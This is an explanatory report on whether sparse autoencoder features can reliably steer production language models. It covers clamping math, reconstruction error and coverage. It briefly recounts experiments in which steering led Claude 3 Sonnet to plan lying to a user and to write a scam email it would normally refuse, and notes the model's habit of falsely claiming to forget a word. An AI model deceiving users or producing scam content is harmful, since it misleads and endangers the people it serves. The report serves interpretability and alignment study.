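# Can sparse autoencoder features be trusted to steer production language models?

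## How a sparse autoencoder produces a steering vector

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, using billions of numerical parameters that no person wrote. Developers usually change its behaviour by rewording its instructions or training it further on new examples. Feature steering instead changes the model's internal state while it runs. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break that state into a large number of components called features. Many features respond to something a person would recognise, such as a particular landmark or a bug in a computer program. Turning a feature up or down changes what the model writes.

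In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then a production model, meaning one that the public uses. The model began to describe itself as the bridge. They also found features for deception, flattery and the making of biological weapons. This interests people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because weakening a deception feature might make a model less deceptive. Whether a developer could rely on this method in a production model depends on several separate things going right, and most of them are hard to judge without knowing what adjusting a feature does inside the model.

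### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one list of numbers per token, called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers exchange information through the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes linear readings of the stream (weighted sums of its entries), computes something from them and adds the result back in. Whatever is added stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite. An experimenter can therefore steer the model by adding a vector to the stream. If the vector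 is added at layer 20, every later layer reads it along with layer 20's own output.

To treat the added vector as standing for a concept, researchers rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Early support came from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that even this evidence was patchy, since one popular set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

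The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis (every concept a model uses is a direction) from a weak version (some are). The strong version is false. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two openly available models, arrange the days of the week in a circle, where the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector represents "one day later". Feature steering needs only the weak version, but the particular concept being steered must be a direction in the model and layer being used, and Lee and colleagues argue that evidence for one combination of concept, model and layer does not carry over to another. How the concept is defined can also matter. In a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" discs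 from "yours" with 99% accuracy.

Even if a linear classifier can detect a concept along some direction, adding a vector in that direction may not change the concept. According to the survey, Park and co-authors showed that detection and steering are linked under a suitable choice of geometry, but only at the last layer, just before the model chooses its next token. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were in the middle of the network, where no such result applies, so the effects of steering have to be tested by experiment.

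A residual stream has between hundreds and tens of thousands of dimensions, and a capable model presumably represents more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation, *superposition*: a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives them directions that are almost at right angles. They trained tiny networks to squeeze artificial concepts through a narrow layer and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important of five and dropped the rest. When each concept was rare, the network fitted in extra ones by using directions that were not all at right angles. This caused interference, so an active concept made its neighbours look slightly active too. Interference seldom matters when concepts are rare, because two neighbours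 are seldom present at once.

Because of superposition, concepts can't be read off the individual entries of an activation, which is why an SAE is needed. Superposition is also a reason to be cautious about steering. A network can tolerate interference between concepts because most of them are absent at any given time, but steering makes one direction strong at every token, including those where the concept would never have come up.

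### The autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes one number for each of $M$ features, where $M$ (the dictionary size) is much larger than the number of entries in $x$:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

The weights $w_j$ and the offset $b_j$ come from training, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The result, $f_j(x)$, is the activation level of feature $j$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

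$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a vector in the space of the model's activations, the *decoder direction* of feature $j$. It is the vector that feature steering uses. Training adjusts all these parameters so as to minimise, over a very large sample of recorded activations, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} f_j(x)\, \lVert d_j \rVert$$

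The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. The penalty includes the factor $\lVert d_j \rVert$, the length of the direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking every activation level and lengthening every direction to match. From here on, every $d_j$ has length 1.

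Templeton and colleagues used this loss, which enforces sparsity through an *L1* penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the activation levels that pushes weak ones to zero. A *TopK* SAE needs no penalty because its encoder keeps the $k$ largest activation levels for each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues designed the *JumpReLU* SAE (*Jumping Ahead*, 2024), in which each feature has a learned threshold below which its activation level becomes zero, and the penalty counts active features regardless of how strongly they activate.

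The choice between these designs affects steering because an L1 penalty penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, so the SAE systematically underestimates how active its features are. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case: with $\lambda = 1$ and a single feature whose true level is 1, the loss is lowest at a level of ½. If someone then sets that feature to zero to remove the concept, the edit subtracts only ½ and leaves the other half in the model.

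The training loss has no term for concepts, so training yields millions of numbered features without names. The names come later, when a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description. This label summarises when $f_j$ is high, which the encoder determines, while steering adds $d_j$, which comes from the decoder. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defend using the decoder direction as the feature's representation because weights that are good at detecting a signal need not point along it. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a description of the text that activates a feature also describes the effect of adding its direction.

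### Setting a feature to a chosen value

In feature steering as Templeton and colleagues practise it, and as Jørgensen and Hansen write it out, the experimenter *clamps* a feature, fixing its activation level at a chosen value $\alpha$ while the model runs. At each token the procedure starts by running the SAE on the activation and recording what the SAE fails to rebuild, the reconstruction error:

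$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

Next it replaces $f_j(x)$ with $\alpha$, leaves all the other activation levels as they were, and decodes:

$$\hat{x}' = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i(x)\, d_i + \alpha\, d_j = \hat{x} + (\alpha - f_j(x))\, d_j$$

Finally it adds the error back and hands the result to the next layer:

$$x' = \hat{x}' + e = x + (\alpha - f_j(x))\, d_j$$

The offset, the other features and the error all cancel, leaving the original activation plus a multiple of one vector. So clamping is the same as adding a steering vector whose size depends on the input. Adding the error back matters in practice because the model would otherwise run on a somewhat inaccurate reconstruction at every token, even before any steering.

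An example with three dimensions and two features shows what the formula does. Let the decoder directions be $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Both have length 1, and they overlap: their dot product is 0.6. Let the activation be $x = (2.6, 0.8, 0.5)$, let the encoder assign level 2 to the first feature and level 1 to the second, and let the decoder's offset be zero. The reconstruction is

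$$\hat{x} = 2\,(1, 0, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.6, 0.8, 0)$$

and the error is $e = (0, 0, 0.5)$, since neither feature reaches the third dimension. Clamping the second feature to 5 gives $2d_1 + 5d_2 = (5.0, 4.0, 0)$, and with the error restored

$$x' = (5.0, 4.0, 0.5)$$

The shortcut agrees: $x + (5 - 1)\,d_2 = (2.6 + 2.4,\ 0.8 + 3.2,\ 0.5)$.

The edit leaves the first feature at level 2 in the SAE's decomposition. But later layers take linear readings directly from the residual stream, and a reading along $d_1$ rises from 2.6 to 5.0. The rise of 2.4 is the size of the push, 4, times the overlap, 0.6. An encoder can correct for the overlap. For example, one that computes $x_1 - 0.75x_2$ for the first feature and $1.25x_2$ for the second gives levels 2 and 1 before the edit, and 2 and 5 after it. Perhaps the model's own layers do something similar, but nothing in the procedure guarantees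 it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a paper on predicting which features steer well, starts from the premise that steering never affects only its target. In one of its illustrations, a feature whose direction has many close neighbours makes a model refuse requests at a much lower strength than an isolated feature does.

The alternative to clamping is to add the same multiple of the feature's direction whatever the input, $x' = x + \alpha d_j$. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs as development tools for language models, uses this method. It first compares feature activations on two sets of examples, one with the target property and one without, and picks the features that best distinguish them. It then adds the chosen direction with a positive $\alpha$ to amplify the feature or a negative $\alpha$ to suppress it.

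The two methods are identical where a feature is inactive ($f_j(x) = 0$), as any given feature is at most tokens. They differ where the concept is already present. If the second feature in the example were already at 5, clamping it to 5 would do nothing, and if it were at 6, clamping would lower it by 1. Fixed addition would push by the same amount in every case. The difference matters most for suppression. Clamping a feature to zero acts only on tokens where the feature is active, whereas subtracting a fixed multiple of $d_j$ also drives the activation below zero along that direction on text unrelated to the concept.

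Papers sometimes define these terms differently. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) defines clamping without an encoder, as replacing the activation's component along the steering vector with a constant. In the example, $x$ has a component of 2.2 along $d_2$, of which 1.2 comes from the first feature because the two directions overlap. Clamping to 5 by this definition moves the activation by 2.8 along $d_2$, compared with 4 in the SAE version, and the result is $(4.28, 3.04, 0.5)$.

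Steering strengths are even harder to compare. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds the direction at every token, including the formatting tokens of the chat template, with multipliers from −2,000 to 1,000. In one of its models, a version of Qwen, activations have an average length of 1,577 over the prompt and only about 840 over the reply, so a push of 1,000 is roughly 63% of the average activation length in the prompt and 119% in the reply. By contrast, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) steers only at the last token of the prompt, by a quarter of one standard deviation of the feature's usual variation. If steering were found to be precise at the second scale, we could infer very little about its precision at the first.

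Increasing the strength also does not always produce a steadily stronger effect. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that scores steered text for fluency, instruction-following and the presence of the target concept, uses fixed addition in its main tests and clamping in a side comparison. With clamping, low settings raised the concept score and damaged instruction-following, much as high settings did, a pattern the paper calls odd. The best strength also varied by concept. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore tune it separately for every feature, trying values from 100 to 575.

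### The Claude 3 Sonnet experiments

Before 2024, researchers had mostly trained SAEs on small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work at commercial scale. Templeton and colleagues tested it on the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic was then selling. They recorded residual-stream activations halfway through the network, where they expected to find abstract concepts, and trained three SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The training data was all text and included none of the human-and-assistant dialogues on which Anthropic had tuned the model, yet some features responded to pictures and steering worked in ordinary chats.

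The steering experiments clamped one feature at every token and kept the error term, as in the derivation above. They measured strength in multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data, and most used multiples between −10 and 10.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from the largest SAE. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones were on similar bridges and other tourist sights. It also responded to photographs of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. Clamping the feature to 10 times its maximum activation led the model to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for transport infrastructure to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

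The code error feature is more informative because its label took some work to establish and the team steered with it in both directions. They first noticed it responding to a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python function. It also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose, so "typo detector" was the wrong label. When the team clamped the feature high on a program without a bug, the model produced an error message anyway. When they clamped it to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output of the correct program. If the prompt also ended with the characters that mark a new line of code, the model rewrote the program without the bug. Templeton and colleagues concede that this last result depended on the details of the prompt. Still, an effect that reverses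 with the sign of the clamp is better evidence for the label than frequent mentions of errors, which a vaguely related direction might also produce.

Other features were more directly related to safety. Clamping a secrecy feature to 5 times its maximum led the model to plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. A scam-email feature made it write a scam email, which its training would normally have led it to refuse. In one experiment, steering made the model more honest. When a user asks Sonnet to forget a word, it normally claims falsely to have done so, because the word is still in its input. With a feature for inner conflict clamped to twice its maximum, the model admitted that it could not forget the word and repeated it.

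These demonstrations, on features that the researchers chose, show that a direction from an SAE can control a production model in a way that fits its label. This was a real result for a method untried at that scale. However, the researchers gave no success rate over a random sample of features, so we don't know how often the method works, and they did not measure what else changed in the steered model. The paper acknowledges these limits and states that it has not shown any feature to be useful for safety.

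"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that features usually had to be clamped outside their natural range to produce interesting behaviour. At extremes such as 100 times the maximum, the model broke down and repeated a single token. The paper suggests that such high values may be necessary because a concept normally activates several related features together, while the experiments changed only one. If so, a single feature controls only part of a concept, and values high enough to steer the model without breaking it already produce activations unlike any that occurred in training.

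### Rival methods and the argument for trust

Steering vectors can also be computed without an SAE. A *contrastive vector*, for example, is the average activation on prompts that show some behaviour minus the average on prompts that show its opposite. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), early versions used a single pair of prompts, and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) extended the method to many pairs. *Prompting* means asking for the behaviour in words, for instance through standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message. *Fine-tuning* means training the model further on examples of the behaviour, which permanently changes its parameters.

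A developer therefore needs a reason to use an SAE feature instead of a simpler method. Templeton and colleagues compared features with contrastive vectors in seven cases where feature steering had already worked. They built each contrastive vector from the handful of examples they had used to find the feature. In two cases, gender bias and agreement, the contrastive vector steered about as well. In the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature gave useful results. The test favours features because it includes only cases where they had succeeded and gives the contrastive vectors little data. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive vectors may do as well or better when examples are plentiful. They claim that the advantage of features is that an SAE finds them without anyone specifying a target, so it can reveal something nobody thought to look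 for. That would be valuable for alignment, since a developer can't write contrasting prompts for an unwanted behaviour that no one has noticed yet.

The case for relying on feature steering in a production model then comes down to an argument with five premises:

1. The SAE captures what matters in the model's activations. Steering can use only the directions that the SAE has learned, and whatever sits in the error term passes through untouched.
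2. The relevant concept has a feature, and that feature is a real unit of the model's own computation. A feature that merely reflects how someone trained the SAE would not do.
3. The feature's label, which comes from the text that activates it, predicts what happens when someone turns it up or down.
4. Steering leaves other behaviour alone.
5. The effect survives the later layers of the network, and it survives combination with other features when a developer steers several at once.

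The Golden Gate Bridge experiment mainly tests the third premise, and only for one feature. Any of the five premises can fail even if the other four hold, so this report examines each in turn, starting with what the SAE leaves out.

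## Reconstruction error: what the autoencoder leaves out

Clamping adds back the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, so a steered model keeps the information in the error, but no feature can adjust that information. How much this limits steering depends on the error's size and content, and on whether the developer wants to strengthen or remove a concept.

### Measuring the error

The most direct measure is the *mean squared error*, the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ over a large sample of tokens. Its scale differs from model to model, so researchers divide it by the error of a trivial reconstruction that always outputs the average activation $\bar{x}$:

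$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

This is the fraction of variance unexplained, and *variance explained* is $1 - \mathrm{FVU}$.

Neither number measures whether the missing part matters to later layers. To test this, researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at every token, this time without adding the error back, and measure the rise in *next-token loss*. This loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so a rise means worse predictions. A stricter variant, the KL divergence, compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the replacement.

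An SAE can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, because variance explained weights all directions equally while later layers respond to some directions far more strongly than others. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, illustrate this with a model's last step, which converts the final activation into a score for each possible output. If that step multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error in the second. They trained SAEs on three small language models, with and without this scaling. SAEs trained without the scaling reconstructed the activation better in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and sparsity tested, while SAEs trained with it reconstructed the output scores better in 17.

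Other work finds the same mismatch between reconstruction accuracy and effect on the model's output deeper inside models. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained to preserve the model's output. When both raised the model's loss by a similar amount, the output-trained SAEs reproduced the activation's direction much less accurately. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) doubled the number of active features per token from 80 to 160 in SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B. Variance explained hardly changed, but the SAEs generally harmed the model's predictions less.

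Another weakness of variance explained is that a single direction may hold nearly all of the variance. Many language models produce *massive activations*, which are enormous values in a few entries of the activation, often at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that one direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers it studied. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. If it holds a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported unexplained fraction. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Since massive activations can be nearly the same whatever the text is about, most concepts worth steering probably lie outside that direction,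 where the error is 33%.

### How much is missing in large models

The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active features per token. The remaining variance, up to 35%, was in the error term, which none of their features captured.

Gao and colleagues studied how the error shrinks as the dictionary grows. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, first scaling every activation to the same length. The unexplained fraction followed a power law in the number of features $n$, plus a constant that depends only on the number of active features per token. At 128 active features, their coefficients reduce to roughly

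$$L(n) \approx 2.1\, n^{-0.22} + 0.18$$

By this formula, an SAE with 16 million features would leave 23% of the variance unexplained, and one with a billion features, far more than Gao and colleagues trained, would leave 20%. No dictionary at that sparsity would get below 18%, and allowing 512 active features would lower this floor only to about 16%. Gao and colleagues had no clear reason to expect a floor, but including one substantially improved the fit. They suggest that activations may contain structure that sparse features cannot capture, with pure noise as the extreme case.

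How serious the reconstruction error seems depends heavily on the scale used to report it. Papers often report *loss recovered*, which is 0% if the SAE does as much damage as setting the layer's activations to zero, and 100% if it does no damage. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2%. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 and the zeroed model a loss of 12. A score of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18, and a gap of 0.18 can correspond to a great deal of training. Gao and colleagues therefore also calculated how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does when running on the reconstructions, and found that it was 10% of what GPT-4 had used. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* adds that a full map of the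 concepts in such a model might need billions or trillions of features.

Newer SAEs score even closer to 100%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 98.9% loss recovered for an SAE with about 64,000 features on Qwen3-8B, and 98.4% for one trained on a hundredth of the data. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), three designs for the same model reached 99.1–99.3% on a similar measure. But at detecting a labelled concept with a single feature, the standard design scored 0.67 and the other two about 0.81. Scores this close to the maximum no longer separate good SAEs from mediocre ones, and they do not show that the error is negligible.

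Open collections of SAEs now cover fairly large models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and *Qwen-Scope* covers models with up to 35 billion, with at most 128,000 features per SAE. Delisle and Tan found that the fraction of variance the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs left unexplained was about 2.1 times as high outside the dominant direction as it was overall. Their own SAEs, with 64 active features, left 12–33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Handling the dominant direction separately cut the error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Their SAEs had only four features for each entry of the activation, so a larger effort might do better. Still, together with the results for Claude and GPT-4, their results suggest that an SAE typically misses between about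 a tenth and a third of the variance that could carry concepts.

### What the error consists of

If the error consisted only of concepts too rare or too weak for the current dictionary, a large enough dictionary would capture it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) devised a way to test this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose an activation $x$ is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions and the SAE has learned only some of them. The error is then close to a projection of $x$ onto the missing directions, which is a linear function of $x$. A linear regression should therefore be able to predict the error from the activation.

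They ran this test on published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 247,000 activations. On 150,000 of these they fitted the matrix $B$ that best predicts $e$ from $x$, and they scored it on the rest. This splits the error in two:

$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. $B$ does more than correct for reconstructions that are too short, though those in the Gemma collection are about 10% shorter than the originals. If that were all it did, $Bx$ would point the same way as $x$, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

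Engels and colleagues estimated how much of the error comes from *absent features*, the concepts that a larger SAE would learn, by comparing SAEs of increasing size, each with about 60 active features per token. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as the SAEs grew, while the total error fell along a power law towards a floor. They attribute the part of the total error above the floor to absent features. The floor was higher than the nonlinear error, so some linear error should remain however large the SAE becomes.

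This estimate rests on extrapolation, and in some other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. Further tests still support separating the error into linear and nonlinear parts. A new SAE trained only on the nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, while one trained on the linear error left 54%. The first SAE's features were also about five percentage points less interpretable. A slower but more accurate encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and barely changed the nonlinear part. Restoring either part of the error improved the model's next-token predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

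For steering, absent features are the more hopeful case, because a bigger SAE could supply directions for them. The nonlinear error is harder to interpret. It may contain concepts that the model represents as something other than a direction. It may also contain the SAE's own mistakes, since $e$ must subtract anything in $\hat{x}$ that was never in $x$. An error of 20% therefore does not mean that 20% of the model's concepts are missing. But if the middle-layer pattern continues, scaling alone will not eliminate the error, and developers can expect to work with a sizeable error term indefinitely.

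### Whether SAE errors do unusual harm

An error could also be more damaging than its size suggests. As Engels and colleagues recount, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions hurt a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size did. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they suggested that SAEs systematically discard something the model needs.

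The comparison depends on how the random change is chosen. A random vector in a space with hundreds of dimensions points mostly in directions along which real activations barely vary, and the model may be insensitive to those directions. Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) instead used random directions based on how real activations vary, and found that SAE errors were no longer unusually harmful by comparison.

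The reply seems right about the pathology, and it removes one reason to think SAEs are especially bad at finding what matters. It is less reassuring about steering. If SAE errors resemble the ordinary differences between real activations, they lie in directions the model uses, so a piece of a concept left in the error could have an effect. A fairer baseline also doesn't change the loss of predictive ability that Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-4.

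### Amplifying a concept and removing it

Reconstruction error is a bigger problem for removing a concept than for amplifying it. To amplify a concept, a developer needs only a decoder direction that overlaps with it, and can raise the feature's clamped value until the effect appears. The error stays the same size, so it matters less as the clamped value rises. To remove a concept, the developer can subtract only what the SAE has attributed to the feature, so any part of the concept in the error remains.

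The earlier three-dimensional example, with $x = (2.6, 0.8, 0.5)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ at level 1 and $e = (0, 0, 0.5)$, shows the asymmetry. Suppose that the model's own direction for the concept is $c = (0, 0.8, 0.6)$, which the feature matches only in part. A later layer that reads the activation along $c$ gets

$$c \cdot x = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.94$$

The second feature contributes 0.64 of this and the error contributes 0.30. Setting the feature to zero gives $x' = (2.0, 0, 0.5)$ and lowers the reading to 0.30, so about a third of the concept remains. This SAE is very good by the usual standards, since the error is only 3% of the activation's squared length ($0.25$ out of $7.65$). An SAE can therefore have a high average score and still leave a large part of one particular concept in the error.

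Each way of removing the remainder has a drawback. The last column of the table shows the reading along the first feature's direction, which the developer wants to keep at 2.6.

| Edit | Resulting activation | Reading along $c$ | Reading along $d_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8, 0.5) | 0.94 | 2.60 |
| Clamp feature 2 to 5 | (5.0, 4.0, 0.5) | 3.50 | 5.00 |
| Clamp feature 2 to 0 | (2.0, 0, 0.5) | 0.30 | 2.00 |
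| Clamp feature 2 to −0.47 | (1.72, −0.38, 0.5) | 0 | 1.72 |
| Clamp feature 2 to 0 and drop the error | (2.0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2.00 |
| Subtract the component along $c$ | (2.6, 0.05, −0.06) | 0 | 2.60 |

Clamping the feature to a negative value can cancel the remainder, but the right value depends on the error at each token, and the clamp disturbs the first feature more. It also sets the clamped feature to a level that the encoder never produces. Dropping the error works in this example, but in GPT-4 it would mean running on the reconstructions alone, with the loss of performance described above. Subtracting the component along $c$ is the cleanest edit, but the developer has to know $c$, perhaps from a contrastive vector or a classifier trained on labelled text, and the edit then no longer uses the SAE.

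The asymmetry matters for alignment because many of the hoped-for uses of steering are removals, such as making a model less deceptive. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration was an amplification, so it is weak evidence about removals. Templeton and colleagues did suppress a feature when they made Claude 3 Sonnet ignore a bug, but they clamped the code error feature to a large negative value, which might have overcome whatever part of the concept a clamp to zero would leave.

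### Whether the remainder matters

A defender of feature steering can reply that a weak trace of a concept may not affect a model's output. If a later layer responds only to readings above 0.5, a remainder of 0.30 has no effect on it. Some evidence supports this. When Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2's activations along the direction of an SAE's error, the output typically changed little at first, and the change then grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

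That plateau is weaker support than it looks, because it concerns small movements away from a normal activation, averaged over ordinary text. A rare behaviour could change a lot without affecting that average. Whether a movement counts as small also depends on how strongly later layers respond to its direction. In the three small models that Xiao and Wilson studied, even the last step amplifies some directions 14 to 79 times as much as others.

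In at least one case, the error carries information that a model needs. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report from an AI Safety Camp project, studied how Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". In all but the final two layers, the team replaced the errors at the last token with their averages over many sentences. On a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance without information about the particular sentence, the score fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.8 and 0.9, so the model seems to have computed those features partly from information in earlier errors. Transplanting an error from a sentence whose subject differed in number also shifted the model towards the wrong verb.

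These results make it plausible that a concept could still affect behaviour after its feature is removed. They don't establish it, because the team removed the errors and kept the features, whereas suppressing a feature does the reverse. Replacing errors in many layers at once may also have produced activations unlike the model's normal ones. One reader commenting on the report proposed restoring the linear and nonlinear errors separately. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the errors might just be keeping activations in their normal range.

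A direct test of suppression would start with a concept whose direction $c$ researchers have found without an SAE, and a behaviour that depends on it. They would clamp the feature to zero and run the model on prompts that strongly elicit the behaviour, first with the error intact and then with the error's component along $c$ removed. As a control, they would instead remove an equally long piece of the error in another direction that real activations use. If the behaviour is equally rare in all three conditions, the error along $c$ is harmless for that concept and that model. If it becomes rarer only when the component along $c$ is removed, clamping the feature alone was not enough to suppress it. Varying the size of that component would then show how small it must be before a developer could rely on clamping the feature to zero.

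## Coverage: which concepts a larger dictionary finds

To suppress a concept by clamping, a developer first needs a feature for it. *Coverage* is the share of a model's concepts that have their own feature. Coverage of a concept can fail in three ways: the SAE may have no feature for it, it may have several narrower features but none for the whole concept, or it may have a feature that seems right but stays at zero on some instances. For a developer trying to make a model less deceptive, a feature that responds to most kinds of lie but not others is more dangerous than a missing one. The developer would soon notice that a deception feature was missing, but steering with the incomplete feature could pass every test they thought to run.

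Researchers measure coverage by picking a family of concepts whose members they can list, such as cities, and counting how many have features. They can't calculate coverage for a whole model because nobody has a complete list of the concepts it represents.

### Testing one concept at a time

Templeton and colleagues did this for their three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short phrase naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five most active features on the final token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically gave the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the feature detected. The standard was fairly lenient. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, but "especially" Feynman was just enough to pass.

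Even by this standard, the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs. Sonnet can list all the boroughs when asked and can name tens of streets in many of them, so the SAE does not capture some of the model's knowledge.

The test misses any relevant feature ranked below fifth, and it may count a feature whose explanation is wrong. Tests of this kind can also favour large dictionaries by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, matched features to human-labelled concepts and found that scores rose with dictionary size even for untrained SAEs. Once that baseline was subtracted, one design scored best at 512 features and worse at larger sizes, while another kept improving up to 2,048. The Claude test probably avoids most of this inflation because it looks at only five features per concept,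 whatever the dictionary size.

### How rare a concept can be

A larger dictionary gains fewer usable features than its size suggests, because some features never activate. Templeton and colleagues called a feature *dead* if it stayed at zero throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead features rose steeply with size:

| Features in the SAE | Dead | Live | Frequency at which a concept has an even chance of a feature |
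|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | about 1 in 12 million |

The last column follows from a rule that the team found by testing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data. This is a little rough, because a search for the element lead also finds the verb. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. In all three SAEs, a concept's chance of having a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the results for the three SAEs fell on roughly the same curve.

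By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. If 65% of features stayed dead, the dictionary would need $1/0.35 \approx 2.9$ billion features in total. This estimate is rough because it extends the rule to dictionaries about 85 times larger than any it was based on. The dead share might keep climbing, although Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce it. The definition of "dead" would also have to change, because a feature that activated only on a once-in-a-billion concept would stay at zero in about 99% of 10-million-token samples. The team would therefore almost always have counted it as dead. Some of the dead features in the largest SAE may have responded to very rare concepts.

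Later work on image models shows the same dependence on frequency. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAE features picked out common fish body parts well and rare ones much less well.

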